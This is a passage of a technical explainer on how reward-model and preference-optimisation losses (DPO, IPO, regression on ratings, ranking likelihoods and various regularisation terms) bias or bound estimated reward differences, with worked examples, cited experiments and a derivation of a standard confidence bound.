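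Developers choose β to keep the language model near its starting point, but β cannot do this when labels are unanimous. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the result is the same for every positive β. A larger β changes how fast h grows during training, but not where it ends up. h can also become very large when labels are only nearly unanimous. With β = 0.1 and a preference of 99%, the optimal h is 46, which multiplies the odds of a against b by about 10²⁰.

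Overfitting is worse when each pair has only a few labels, because they often all agree by chance. In an example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time. If three people compare the pair, all three choose A 51% of the time. The optimal reward gap under DPO is then infinite, as it would be if people always preferred A.

The usual two-stage pipeline trains a separate reward model with the same cross-entropy loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this pipeline is still safer because reward models are underfitted in practice. Developers regularise them and stop training early, which keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can constrain the policy. This explanation is plausible, but the protection is partial. When β = 0.1, a reward difference of 5 still shifts the optimal log odds by 50.

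### IPO's finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace overfitting to the use of log odds. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.6% increases the log odds by about as much as raising it from 50% to 73%, so a method that maximises log odds rewards the small improvement about as much as the large one. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), maximises the preference probability minus the same KL penalty. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the penalty still limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, even when every label agrees.

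In practice, IPO minimises the squared distance between h and 1/(2β), with h measured in favour of the chosen response. In reward units this is the loss (Δ − ½)² from the table. Unlike cross-entropy, it penalises a lead that is too large as well as one that is too small. For a pair on its own, the expected loss is

p(Δ − ½)² + (1 − p)(−Δ − ½)²,

which is smallest at Δ = p − ½. No preference, however strong, can push the estimate beyond ½. With β = 0.1, the log odds then move by at most 5.

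When the data contain many responses to a prompt, the population solution is

Δ̂ = P(a beats a random response) − P(b beats a random response),

where the random response comes from the distribution that generated the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that this optimum is unique if the original language model and the data cover the same responses. The estimate does not require the Bradley-Terry model to be true. If it is true, the response with the higher true reward also has the higher win rate, so the order is right. The size is not: a true difference of 1 becomes 0.23 and a true difference of 3 becomes 0.45. Someone who wants Δ* has swapped a possibly infinite error for a systematic one.

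IPO is especially simple for a linear reward. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) notes that the problem becomes ordinary linear regression, with a closed-form solution. In reward units the solution is

θ̂ = ½ Σ⁻¹ z̄,

where z̄ is the average feature difference, chosen minus rejected, and Σ is the comparison covariance, the average of zzᵀ over the data. The estimate is finite whenever Σ is invertible, even if some setting of the weights gets every label right.

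A finite estimate can still have the wrong sign. In the earlier three-option example, where one person compared options 1 and 3, IPO estimates the difference for that pair as ½ instead of infinity. But in 27% of datasets the estimate is −½, which wrongly ranks option 3 above option 1. IPO limits the size of every difference, whether it is well supported or due to chance, so the estimate would still be ½ after a thousand unanimous labels.

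The squared loss also extracts no more information about Δ* than cross-entropy does. The standard error of IPO's estimate for a single pair is √(p(1 − p)/m), which becomes small as p approaches 1. But converting the estimate back to a Bradley-Terry difference requires taking the log odds of the observed share, which brings back the large standard error of cross-entropy.

DPO and IPO both measure changes relative to the original language model, so a correct sign doesn't guarantee that the trained model gives the preferred response a higher probability. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that IPO can reach zero loss while the language model still gives the rejected response a higher probability. With β = 0.1, this happens if the original model favoured that response by more than about 150 to 1. Wills and colleagues add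 that DPO may make both responses less likely, even when their ratio moves in the right direction.

Replacing DPO with IPO also doesn't fix the errors of a language model that is too inflexible to represent the true order of the responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a one-parameter example with three responses. Both methods rank the best response last when one pair supplies 50 of the 60 comparisons, but not when all three pairs are equally common.

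### Regressing ratings or their differences

When annotators supply numerical ratings, developers can fit each rating separately (value regression) or fit the difference between the ratings of two responses to the same prompt (value difference regression). *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods using squared loss.

They assume that the true reward has two parts:

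r*(x, a) = f*(x, a) + b*(x).

The first part depends on the response, and one of the candidate reward functions matches it exactly. The second part depends only on the prompt and can be anything. For example, annotators may rate every answer to a difficult question one point lower.

Such an offset can cause errors in value regression. If easy questions tend to receive both longer answers and higher ratings, a model that cannot represent the offset may fit the higher ratings using length. It will then score long answers higher within a prompt too, where length may make no difference. In value difference regression, the offset b*(x) cancels before fitting, as the constant c(x) does in pairwise comparisons, leaving only f*(x, a) − f*(x, b) to fit.

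Lee and colleagues first prove error bounds for a finite class of M candidate functions. They subtract each prompt's average from the estimated and the true rewards and then take the mean squared error, which is half the mean squared error in Δ for two randomly drawn responses. The data consist of N_x prompts with N_a responses each, or N = N_x·N_a ratings in total. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of value regression is at most

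2ε + [(22F² + 4FR)/N_x + 18s²/N] log(M/δ),

and the error of value difference regression is at most

(8/3) [7F²/N_x + (12s² + 8FR)/N] log(2M/δ).

Here F is the largest score any candidate assigns and R is the largest possible rating, both in absolute value, and s² is a bound on the variance of the rating noise. The approximation error ε is the smallest mean squared error any candidate achieves when predicting the true reward, including its offset. This residual term does not shrink with more prompts or responses, but differencing removes it entirely.

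The 2ε appears in an upper bound that could be loose, so it does not by itself establish that value regression fails. Lee and colleagues therefore construct a problem in which value regression leads to worse choices with high probability whenever there are enough prompts. On the same problem, the probability that value difference regression leads to the best choices approaches 1 exponentially fast as prompts are added.

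### More prompts or more responses per prompt

The bounds contain terms divided by N, which shrink with every additional rating, and terms divided by N_x, which shrink only with additional prompts. Differencing moves the term containing FR from the second group to the first, which matters when ratings vary over a much wider range than the candidates' scores.

The example bounds below are for 1,000 candidates, F = 1, R = 5, s² = 1, δ = 5% and no approximation error.

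| Data | Bound for value regression | Bound for value difference regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, 8 responses each | 0.044 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 prompts, 64 responses each | 0.042 | 0.022 |
| 80,000 prompts, 8 responses each | 0.0055 | 0.0048 |

The second and third rows contain the same number of ratings, but the third has much smaller bounds. With 10,000 prompts, the bound for value difference regression cannot fall below about 0.020, however many responses each prompt has. Extra responses provide more information about the same prompts but, without further assumptions, none about unseen prompts. If the prompt offsets caused an approximation error of 1, every number in the value regression column would rise by 2.

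A linear reward is one such assumption, because all prompts share the same weights. With enough prompts, the leading term in the bound for value difference regression is s²d_C/N, up to logarithmic factors, where d_C is the number of feature directions that vary within prompts. Only the total number of ratings then matters. The bound for value regression still includes ε and other misspecification terms, one of which shrinks only as prompts are added.

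### Why neither regression always wins for linear rewards

Differencing discards the absolute level of the ratings, and that level is useful information when the linear model is exactly right. Lee and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two kinds of response, a common one with feature 1 and a rare one with feature 2. Under the linear model their rewards are θ and 2θ, so they differ by θ. Value regression can estimate this difference from ratings of the common response alone, but value difference regression learns only from pairs that contain both kinds. If 1% of responses are rare, fewer than 2% of random pairs contain both, and the variance part of value regression's error is at most about a hundredth of that of value difference regression.

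Value regression's advantage depends on the ratings having no offset. If annotators add a point to every rating, much of that point ends up in value regression's estimate of θ and makes its estimate of the difference wrong, while value difference regression is unaffected.

Another of their examples favours differencing even without an offset. One feature describes only the prompt and is rarely active, while the other describes the response and varies evenly. Value regression must estimate the weight of the rare feature, which makes a normally small term in its bound large. Differencing cancels this feature, so the term stays small. Which method has the lower error for a linear reward therefore depends on the size of the offset and on how the features vary within and between prompts.

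Their experiments are consistent with this. In simulations with 200 prompts and eight responses per prompt, value regression chose better responses when there was no offset. When informative pairs were rare, it went from choosing better responses to choosing worse ones as the offset grew.

They also trained linear reward models on the internal representations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using 800 training prompts and ratings from three existing reward models. With 64 or more rated responses per prompt, value difference regression chose significantly better responses for all three sources of ratings. At 512 responses, it reduced the average gap in reward between the chosen response and the best one by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Each linear model had 3,072 weights to estimate, so 64 responses per prompt gave about 17 ratings per weight. Few human feedback datasets contain that many rated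 responses per prompt.

These results do not transfer directly to binary choices. A choice between two responses gives no rating for either, so a developer with only such labels cannot run value regression. The cancellation of b*(x) carries over to cross-entropy on within-prompt comparisons, but the noise in a binary label changes with Δ*, and the estimate can be infinite. Neither happens in the squared-loss bounds. Lee and colleagues leave to future work whether similar trade-offs hold for the Bradley-Terry loss.

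Comparing only responses to the same prompt can also leave too little variation to learn from. In their simulated-annotator experiments, Sun and colleagues got better reward models by comparing responses to different prompts, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Their annotator scored every prompt with one fixed function. A person would have to decide whether a good poem is better than a good answer to a tax question, and any prompt-specific offset in that judgement would no longer cancel out.

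### Rankings of several responses

When people rank K responses, developers can either split the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, as InstructGPT's did, or use the likelihood of the whole ranking. That likelihood usually comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry. It assumes that a person picks response a as the best with probability proportional to exp(r(x, a)), removes it, and picks again from the rest in the same way.

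Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the true weights of a linear reward if this model holds and the comparisons determine those weights. The full likelihood has the lower asymptotic variance, so its random error is smaller when n, the number of rankings, is large. Their finite-sample bounds suggest the reverse, because the confidence width for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K² (81 for nine responses), which they attribute to a loose proof.

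When rankings are split into pairs, the error bound decreases with the number of rankings, n, and not with the number of pairs. This is expected because pairs from the same ranking are not independent.

The full likelihood also depends more on how people produce their rankings. If they repeatedly remove the worst response instead of picking the best, the Plackett-Luce likelihood is wrong, even though each pair on its own can still follow the Bradley-Terry model. In that case, splitting the ranking into pairs still estimates the right differences, but with more variance than a correctly specified likelihood.

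## What each regularisation term does to the estimated differences

With many labels, cross-entropy recovers the true reward difference, but with a single label its estimate is infinite. Developers can keep the estimate finite by adding a regularisation term, although *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) notes that most reward models use only the standard pairwise loss. Some regularisation terms shrink the reward differences directly, while others only fix the overall level of the scores, which the labels don't determine.

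### One comparison with a squared penalty

Suppose two responses have a true difference of Δ* = 1 and one person compares them. Let Δ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and add a squared penalty to the loss:

−log σ(Δ) + λΔ²/2.

The slope of the first part is −σ(−Δ) and the slope of the second is λΔ, so the minimum lies where

σ(−Δ) = λΔ.

The solution, s, is finite and positive for every λ above zero. The estimated difference between the better and the worse response is s when the person chooses the better one (73% of the time) and −s otherwise, so the mean squared error is 0.73(s − 1)² + 0.27(s + 1)².

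| λ | Size of the estimate | Mean squared error in Δ | Expected loss on a new comparison | Wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 27% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 1.36 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.82 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 27% |
| Always answering zero | 0 | 1.0 | 0.69 | no sign |

The mean squared error is lowest, at 0.79, when the estimated difference has size 0.46, which requires λ ≈ 0.84. One label gives so little information about the pair that, even with a well-chosen penalty, the estimate is only slightly more accurate than if the label were ignored. The penalty mainly helps by preventing the very large errors in the upper rows.

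At every λ, the estimate favours the response the person chose, so its expected preference accuracy on new comparisons of this pair stays at 61%.

If a developer adds the penalty to the average loss and keeps λ fixed, it causes a bias that remains however many labels are collected. The estimated difference Δ converges to the solution of σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) = λΔ, where Δ* is the true difference. For Δ* = 1, this gives 0.95, 0.68 and 0.18 at λ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Larger differences shrink by a greater proportion. At λ = 0.1, a true difference of 3 becomes 1.44. If the developer adds the same penalty to the summed loss instead, the bias fades as labels are added, because the loss grows with the number of labels and the penalty's weight stays fixed.

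### How a penalty can change signs

A penalty can correct a sign when pairs share scores or features. In the earlier three-option example, 1,000 comparisons put option 1 ahead of option 2 by about 1, and one person compared options 1 and 3. Now add

(λ/2)(r₁² + r₂² + r₃²)

to the summed loss, with λ = 2. If the person chose option 1, the estimate of Δ₁₃ is 0.74. If the person chose option 3, it is 0.10, so option 1 still comes out ahead even though the only direct label says otherwise.

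This happens because the penalty pulls option 3's score towards zero, which lies between the scores of options 1 and 2. A single label isn't enough to lift it above option 1. At λ = 1 the pull is too weak and the estimated difference still has the wrong sign, at −0.18. It changes sign near λ = 1.5.

The correction relies on a rarely compared option being about average. Suppose option 3's true reward were 2, making it the best of the three. People would choose it over option 1 in 73% of comparisons, so without a penalty the estimated difference between the two would have the right sign 73% of the time. With λ = 2, option 1 would always wrongly rank first, whichever option the label favoured.

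### Constraints and penalties on the weights

The norm constraint ‖θ‖ ≤ B and the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² both limit the length of the weight vector in a linear reward model. They behave alike when labels are scarce. With one comparison, for example, limiting the size of the estimated difference Δ to 2 gives the same result as a squared penalty with λ = 0.06.

The regularisation terms have different effects as labels accumulate. The constraint has no effect once the estimate lies inside the limit, so it causes no lasting bias if the true weights satisfy it. If they don't, the bias is permanent. For example, under a limit of 2, the estimate of a true difference of 3 stays at 2 however many people compare the pair.

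A penalty added to the average loss also shrinks the weights of rare features much more than those of common ones. Suppose a feature differs by 1 in only 1% of comparisons, and no other feature differs in those comparisons. It contributes a hundredth as much to the slope of the average loss as a feature that differs by 1 in every comparison, so the penalty affects it as though λ were 100 times larger. If both features have a true weight of 1, then at λ = 0.001 the common feature's estimate is 0.995 and the rare feature's is 0.68. At λ = 0.01, the rare feature's estimate falls to 0.18. This shrinkage reduces noise in the estimates for features that few comparisons cover, but it also shrinks real preferences that rarely show up.

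Penalising the output weights of a language-model reward model may not prevent most of the overfitting. Hong and colleagues write each score as the product of the length of the output weight vector, the length of the feature vector and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. In their training runs, the length of the output weight vector stayed near its initial value of 1, while the distance between the features of chosen and rejected responses kept growing. A penalty on all the network's weights would also affect those features, but its effect on Δ would no longer follow from a simple equation.

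Another approach corrects the scores after fitting. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues tested a pessimistic estimate, which subtracts a confidence width from each option's score, so that rarely compared options lose the most. An infinite estimate stays infinite after a finite subtraction, and the method's guarantee requires bounded scores. The scores in their simulations were unbounded, and the pessimistic estimate overfitted just as the ordinary one did.

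### Penalties on the scores

The squares of two scores split exactly into a part for their level and a part for their difference:

r_a² + r_b² = ½(r_a + r_b)² + ½(r_a − r_b)².

A penalty of λ(r_a² + r_b²) therefore includes the λΔ²/2 term from the opening example. It also pulls the average of the two scores towards zero, which doesn't affect the estimated difference if the model can freely shift all the scores for a prompt by the same amount.

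Some developers penalise only the level of the scores. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for multimodal data, tested a penalty of λ times the average of (r_chosen + r_rejected)², with λ between 0 and 0.1. Subtracting the pair's mean score from both scores makes this term zero without changing Δ. For a pair on its own, the term therefore doesn't change the cross-entropy estimate of Δ, which is infinite if all the labels agree. The default version of BaseReward uses no regularisation.

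The same paper tested dividing each score by the logarithm of the response's length, and found no improvement from this alone. The division changes the differences and makes them depend on the arbitrary level of the scores. For example, adding 1 to both scores would change the normalised difference between a 100-token response and a 1,000-token response by 0.07.

#### Batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation

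Hong and colleagues proposed a penalty on the average score in a batch of m comparisons:

λ[(1/2m) Σ (r_chosen + r_rejected)]².

Differentiating the penalty formula gives the same slope for every response, λ/m times the batch average. The penalty therefore pushes chosen and rejected scores equally and has no direct effect on Δ. A pair with scores of 10 and −10 adds nothing to the penalty because the two scores cancel in the average. The paper instead says that the term penalises unusually large scores, and it gives a gradient proportional to each response's own score.

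Any effect on Δ must therefore come indirectly, through network weights that many responses share. There seems to be such an effect, because Hong and colleagues measured much less variation in feature vector lengths with the term than without it. Why it happens is unclear. At their usual λ of 0.001 and a batch average of 1, the term's gradient is about 50 times smaller than the cross-entropy gradient on a pair with Δ = 3.

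The study compared the term with three other changes to the loss. Each reward model was trained on 51,200 comparisons, with four random seeds per setting. ArmoRM, an existing reward model, labelled the comparisons and supplied the correct answers in the tests. The table shows the share of response pairs that a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model ranked in the same order as ArmoRM. The shares for new prompts are converted from the published rank correlations.

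| Loss | Training prompts, other responses | New prompts | New prompts and new response models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | **81.3%** | 80.8% | 75.3% |
| With batch-wise sum-to-zero | **81.3%** | **81.0%** | **76.0%** |
| Hinge | 81.1% | 80.5% | 75.7% |
| Normalised | 77.9% | 77.9% | 72.4% |
| Boosted margin | 80.3% | 80.1% | 74.7% |

The gain is small, at 0.2 points on new prompts and 0.7 points when the responses also come from new language models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it is below 0.1 points in both cases. Hong and colleagues report that the gap widens as models grow. The individual scores have no reported spread across seeds, so it is hard to tell which of the smaller gains are real.

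The normalised and boosted losses perform worst. The normalised loss divides Δ by √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²). The result can't exceed √2, so the model can't predict a preference stronger than about 80%. The boosted loss adds the single-response classifier loss from the previous section to cross-entropy. With unlimited labels, it inflates a true difference of 1 to 1.37, which works against regularisation.

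A second experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on synthetic comparisons from the Skywork collection and tested on RM-Bench, whose hard pairs differ only subtly.

| λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | **88.4%** | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | **74.3%** | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | **70.2%** |
| 0.01 | **55.7%** | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

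Accuracy rises on hard pairs and falls on easy ones, leaving the overall score at about 70%. The λ = 0 model is Skywork's published one, so it is safer to compare the other three rows with one another. Hong and colleagues argue that the trade is worthwhile because the RM-Bench paper found that hard-pair accuracy best predicts how well a language model performs after training. When they trained a small language model against the λ = 0.001 version, its answers were 39% shorter than with Skywork's reward model, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 9.0% instead of 8.4%. GPT-4 judged those answers, so none of these results depends on new human labels.

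#### Smoothing scores within a response

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* penalises the squared change in score from one token of a response to the next. The developers reason that most tokens barely affect quality, so the score should rarely jump. They block the gradient through the later score in each step, so the penalty moves earlier scores towards later ones and never moves the final score directly. Like the batch-wise term, it can change the difference between two finished responses only through shared weights. The developers report that the penalty regularises the model and makes token-level scores less noisy.

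### Label smoothing and STAR's bounded margin

Label smoothing replaces a label of 1 with 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. The loss becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + εΔ,

which is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the chosen response's lead. *GRAM* (2025) likewise derives its version of label smoothing as a regularised Bradley-Terry loss. For unanimous labels the minimum lies at

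Δ = log((1 − ε)/ε),

or 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1.

*STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training simulated robots from preferences, uses ordinary label smoothing but calls it a "bounded margin". Label smoothing pulls the estimates closer together, whereas the margins in the previous section push them further apart.

Label smoothing biases the estimate for every pair, however many labels the pair has. If people choose a with probability p, the estimate converges to the log odds of (1 − 2ε)p + ε. With ε = 0.1, a true difference of 1 becomes 0.78, a true difference of 3 becomes 1.83, and no estimate can exceed 2.2, even with a thousand unanimous labels. Smoothing also doesn't correct for careless annotators, because random labelling errors already pull the observed share towards 50%. Correcting for them would require a larger estimated difference, and smoothing makes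 it smaller.

The STAR experiments show the benefit of smoothing when labels are scarce. Bai and colleagues removed it from their method and measured how well the simulated robots performed without it.

| Task | Preference labels | With smoothing | Without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run (total reward) | 100 | 713.5 | 609.2 |
| Window Open (success rate) | 100 | 65.0% | 50.0% |
| Sweep Into (success rate) | 4,000 | 81.2% | 59.7% |

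The experiments used five runs of each method per task. Tasks with few labels did best with a larger ε and tasks with many labels with a smaller one, as expected, since ε introduces a bias that more labels don't remove. In plots of learned against true rewards on two tasks, the smoothed version followed the true reward more closely. These plots come closer to measuring error in Δ than most experiments do.

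A script labelled the pairs in these three tasks, always preferring the segment with the higher true reward. Because these labels contain no noise, the experiments test smoothing as a limit on confidence, and its effect may differ with human labels. All the reward models also bounded their output between −1 and 1 at each time step. This limits the estimated differences only loosely, because the Bradley-Terry model sums the rewards over each segment, so two segments of k steps can still differ by as much as 2k.

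The evidence for language models is weaker. *GRAM* reports accuracies of 68.4% and 82.1% without smoothing, 69.1% and 82.5% with standard smoothing, and 70.6% and 83.6% with its own version. These results are for a generative reward model, so the gains may not carry over to one that outputs a score.

### Early stopping and iterative data smoothing

Early stopping limits the estimate without adding anything to the loss. Suppose training on one comparison starts at Δ = 0, and let t be the step size times the number of steps. For small steps, the fitted difference satisfies

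Δ + exp(Δ) = 1 + t.

Stopping training earlier has much the same effect as strengthening the squared penalty. Stopping at t = 0.9, 5.8 or 31 gives the same estimates as setting λ to 1, 0.1 or 0.01, respectively.

Zhu and colleagues show that if every option starts with the same score, a single gradient step makes the estimated difference between two options proportional to the difference in their net wins (wins minus losses). In the three-option example, suppose option 1 beat option 2 in 731 of 1,000 comparisons and lost its one comparison with option 3. Option 1 then has 461 net wins, option 3 has 1 and option 2 has −462. Option 1 ranks first despite the misleading label, as it did with the squared penalty on scores.

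But net wins also depend on how often people compared an option. After this one step, the estimate of Δ₁₃ is only half that of Δ₁₂, although the true differences are equal. Both pairs share a single stopping time, so taking more steps to bring Δ₁₂ close to its true value would also let the rare label distort the estimates more.

Iterative data smoothing changes the labels during training. After each update of the reward model, it also updates each label y, which starts at 0 or 1:

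new y = (1 − β)·y + β·σ(Δ̂).

In the language-model experiments, β was 0.7. If the model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.73 after the first epoch, the label falls from 1 to 0.81. If the model gives it 0.27, the label falls to 0.49, so in the next epoch the model trains on that comparison as roughly a tie.

For a pair on its own, one can calculate where this ends. Let n be the number of labels, q the share that favour a, and α the step size per label. Each step raises Δ̂ by αn times the gap between the average label and σ(Δ̂), and lowers the average label by β times the same gap. The two movements stay in a fixed ratio until the gap closes, at

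q − σ(Δ̂) = (β/αn)Δ̂.

This is the equation for a squared penalty on the summed loss with λ = β/α. The same argument works for any linear reward model whose weights start at zero, again for small steps. Iterative data smoothing then ends at the same estimate as the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖², so it has the same strengths and relies on the same assumption that poorly measured weights are small.

Zhu and colleagues instead prove that their equations for the method settle only at Δ̂ = 0, where the model has lost everything it learned. The estimates are therefore good only after the scores have adapted and before the labels have moved much. For example, if βT is at most 0.05 and αnT is at least 12 after training for time T, the predicted probability lies within 0.10 of an observed share of 0.73. However, their equations assume that the label of a lost comparison always equals one minus the label of a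 won comparison. In the published algorithm, both labels move towards the same prediction, so this assumption fails as soon as Δ̂ leaves zero.

In the simulations where ordinary training overfitted, the expected loss kept falling under iterative data smoothing with α = 0.01 and β = 0.001, although Zhu and colleagues ran only one random seed. In their language-model experiments, models trained against the smoothed reward model kept improving when scored by the larger model that had supplied the labels, while those trained against the ordinary reward model got worse after a few thousand steps. The implementation restored the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss at the end of each epoch, so early stopping may explain part of the benefit.

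### One pair under each term

The table shows the estimate for a single pair of responses. The last two columns assume unlimited labels.

| Term | One label | True difference 1 | True difference 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ∞ | 1 | 3 |
| Squared penalty on the average loss, λ = 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Squared penalty on the summed loss, λ = 0.1 | 1.63 | 1 | 3 |
| Iterative data smoothing, β/α = 0.1 | 1.63 | 1 | 3 |
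| Early stopping on the average loss, t = 5.75 | 1.63 | 0.72 | 1.46 |
| Size of Δ limited to 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| Penalty on the pair's sum or the batch average | ∞ | 1 | 3 |

The terms in the last row affect only the level of the scores. All the others limit the size of the estimated difference, but for an isolated pair they don't change its sign. Accuracy depends only on the sign, so it reflects only the effects these terms have through features shared between pairs. Most published comparisons rely on accuracy and are therefore a poor guide to the error in Δ.

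### Regularising the features

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, regularise the features of the reward model instead of its scores. A new output layer starts with random weights, and training it can distort features that the language model learned from much more text. They therefore keep the original text-generating layer next to the reward layer, with both reading the same features, and minimise

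(1 − α)·(cross-entropy on comparisons) + α·(text-generation loss),

where α now sets the balance between the two losses. The simplest version of the second loss rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the text of the chosen response. Yang and colleagues motivate it by imagining a language model that exploits errors in the reward, but they then loosen the link between the two models, so the derivation doesn't prove anything about the version they trained.

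The text-generation loss can change which features the reward uses, and therefore the signs of the estimated differences, but it can't keep those estimates finite. Multiplying the weights of the reward layer by ten leaves this loss unchanged, and it lowers the cross-entropy if the model already gets every training comparison right.

Yang and colleagues compared it with several alternatives on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. The table shows accuracy on 8,000 held-out comparisons from the same collection and on MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of responses to other prompts.

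| Method | Same source, 400,000 | MT-Bench, 400,000 | Same source, 40,000 | MT-Bench, 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 72.1% | 71.2% | 68.8% | 69.1% |
| With a margin | 72.0% | 72.6% | 69.6% | 71.0% |
| With label smoothing | 71.5% | 71.2% | 68.5% | 71.9% |
| Ensemble of three reward models | 72.8% | **73.7%** | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| With text-generation loss | **73.2%** | 73.4% | **71.5%** | **73.0%** |
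| Frozen features | 63.8% | 69.5% | 63.9% | 68.2% |

On new comparisons from the same source, the text-generation loss adds 1.1 points with the large dataset and 2.7 points with the small one. The regularised model trained on 40,000 comparisons comes within a point of a model trained on 400,000 with cross-entropy alone, as expected if the term mainly prevents the model from fitting noise.

Label smoothing lowers accuracy slightly on the same source. The choice of test comparisons alone gives each accuracy figure a standard error of about 0.5 points, and the results don't include the spread across training seeds, so the drop may be chance. The drop also isn't evidence against using smoothing to reduce the error in Δ, which Yang and colleagues didn't measure.

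The frozen model, which trains only a small nonlinear network on top of fixed features, does worst everywhere. Ten times as much data doesn't improve its results on the same source, so label noise can't be the limiting factor. The features seem to lack the necessary information. This matters for the theory of linear reward models, whose error bounds assume fixed features.

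## Deriving the confidence width and the regularisation residual

Most estimates in the previous section were for one pair at a time. In a linear reward model, all pairs share the weights θ, so the error for one pair depends on every comparison in the data. Lemma 3.1 in the 2023 paper by Zhu and colleagues is the standard bound on this error, and its proof mainly uses the slope of σ and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

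Take n compared pairs with feature differences z and independent labels y, where y = 1 if the person chose the first response and y = 0 otherwise. The pairs are fixed and only the labels are random. The estimate θ̂ minimises the average cross-entropy loss over all weight vectors with ‖θ‖ ≤ B, and the true weights θ* obey the same limit. From here on, L bounds the length of the feature differences z, so every reward difference lies between −LB and LB. (Earlier, L bounded the length of a single feature vector, which made the limit 2LB.)

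Let e = θ̂ − θ* be the error in the weights. The error in Δ for a pair is then Δ̂ − Δ* = eᵀz. For a matrix A, let ‖v‖_A = √(vᵀAv). When A is the comparison covariance Σ, ‖e‖²_Σ is the average of (eᵀz)² over the pairs in the dataset, so ‖e‖_Σ is the root-mean-square error in Δ on those pairs.

### Curvature: why an error in the weights changes the gradient

The gradient of the average loss at θ is the average of (σ(θᵀz) − y)z. If we subtract the gradient at θ* from the gradient at θ̂, the labels cancel. Multiplying what remains by e gives

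average of [σ(θ̂ᵀz) − σ(θ*ᵀz)]·eᵀz.

Both arguments of σ lie between −LB and LB. On that interval the slope of σ is smallest at the two ends, where it equals

γ = 1/(2 + exp(−LB) + exp(LB)).

The bracket therefore has the same sign as eᵀz and at least γ times its size, so the whole average is at least γ‖e‖²_Σ. Here γ is about 0.20 if reward differences stay within 1, and 0.007 if they stay within 5. The printed lemma has the same formula for γ but uses L to bound the length of a single feature vector, while its proof correctly uses 2LB. Letting L bound the length of feature differences instead removes the mismatch.

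Since θ̂ minimises the loss, a small step from θ̂ towards θ* can't lower it, which means that the gradient at θ̂ multiplied by e is at most zero. Call the gradient at the true weights g. Then

γ‖e‖²_Σ ≤ −gᵀe.

Zhu and colleagues derive this inequality from a second-order expansion of the loss. Without label noise, both g and the error on every compared pair would be zero.

### Noise: how large the gradient is at the true weights

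At θ* the gradient is minus the average of εz, where ε = y − σ(θ*ᵀz) is the gap between the label and its probability. Each ε has mean zero and variance p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. To measure g we use the inverse of Σ, so that the result doesn't depend on the units of the features. Because the labels are independent,

expected ‖g‖²_{Σ⁻¹} ≤ (1/4n) · average of zᵀΣ⁻¹z = d/(4n).

The average equals d because it is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, the d × d identity matrix, so each of the d directions in feature space adds at most 1/(4n).

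An inequality for quadratic forms of random variables converts this expectation into a high-probability bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, ‖g‖² is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n. When d is large, requiring more confidence increases the bound only slightly, because lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises log(1/δ) from 3.0 to just 6.9.

If no compared pair differs along some direction, Σ has no inverse. The proof therefore replaces Σ with Σ + λI for some λ > 0, where I is the identity matrix. A direction with eigenvalue s in Σ then contributes s/(s + λ) to the trace instead of 1, so d is still a valid upper bound, though it can be much larger than the trace if the features vary mostly along a few directions.

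### The lemma

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, −gᵀe is at most ‖g‖ times ‖e‖, with the first norm taken under the inverse of Σ + λI and the second under Σ + λI itself. The left side of the curvature inequality still has Σ alone. Both weight vectors are at most B long, so e is at most 2B long, and adding γλ‖e‖² to the left side adds at most 4γλB² to the right:

γ‖e‖²_{Σ+λI} ≤ ‖g‖·‖e‖_{Σ+λI} + 4γλB².

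Solving this quadratic inequality gives ‖e‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ ‖g‖/γ + 2√λ·B. Inserting the bound on ‖g‖ yields the lemma: with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_{Σ+λI} ≤ C√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

C is a constant that does not depend on the data, and Zhu and colleagues do not specify its value. The argument requires fixed features. For neural-network rewards, their bound has an additional term that does not shrink to zero as the number of comparisons grows.

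### From the weights to one pair

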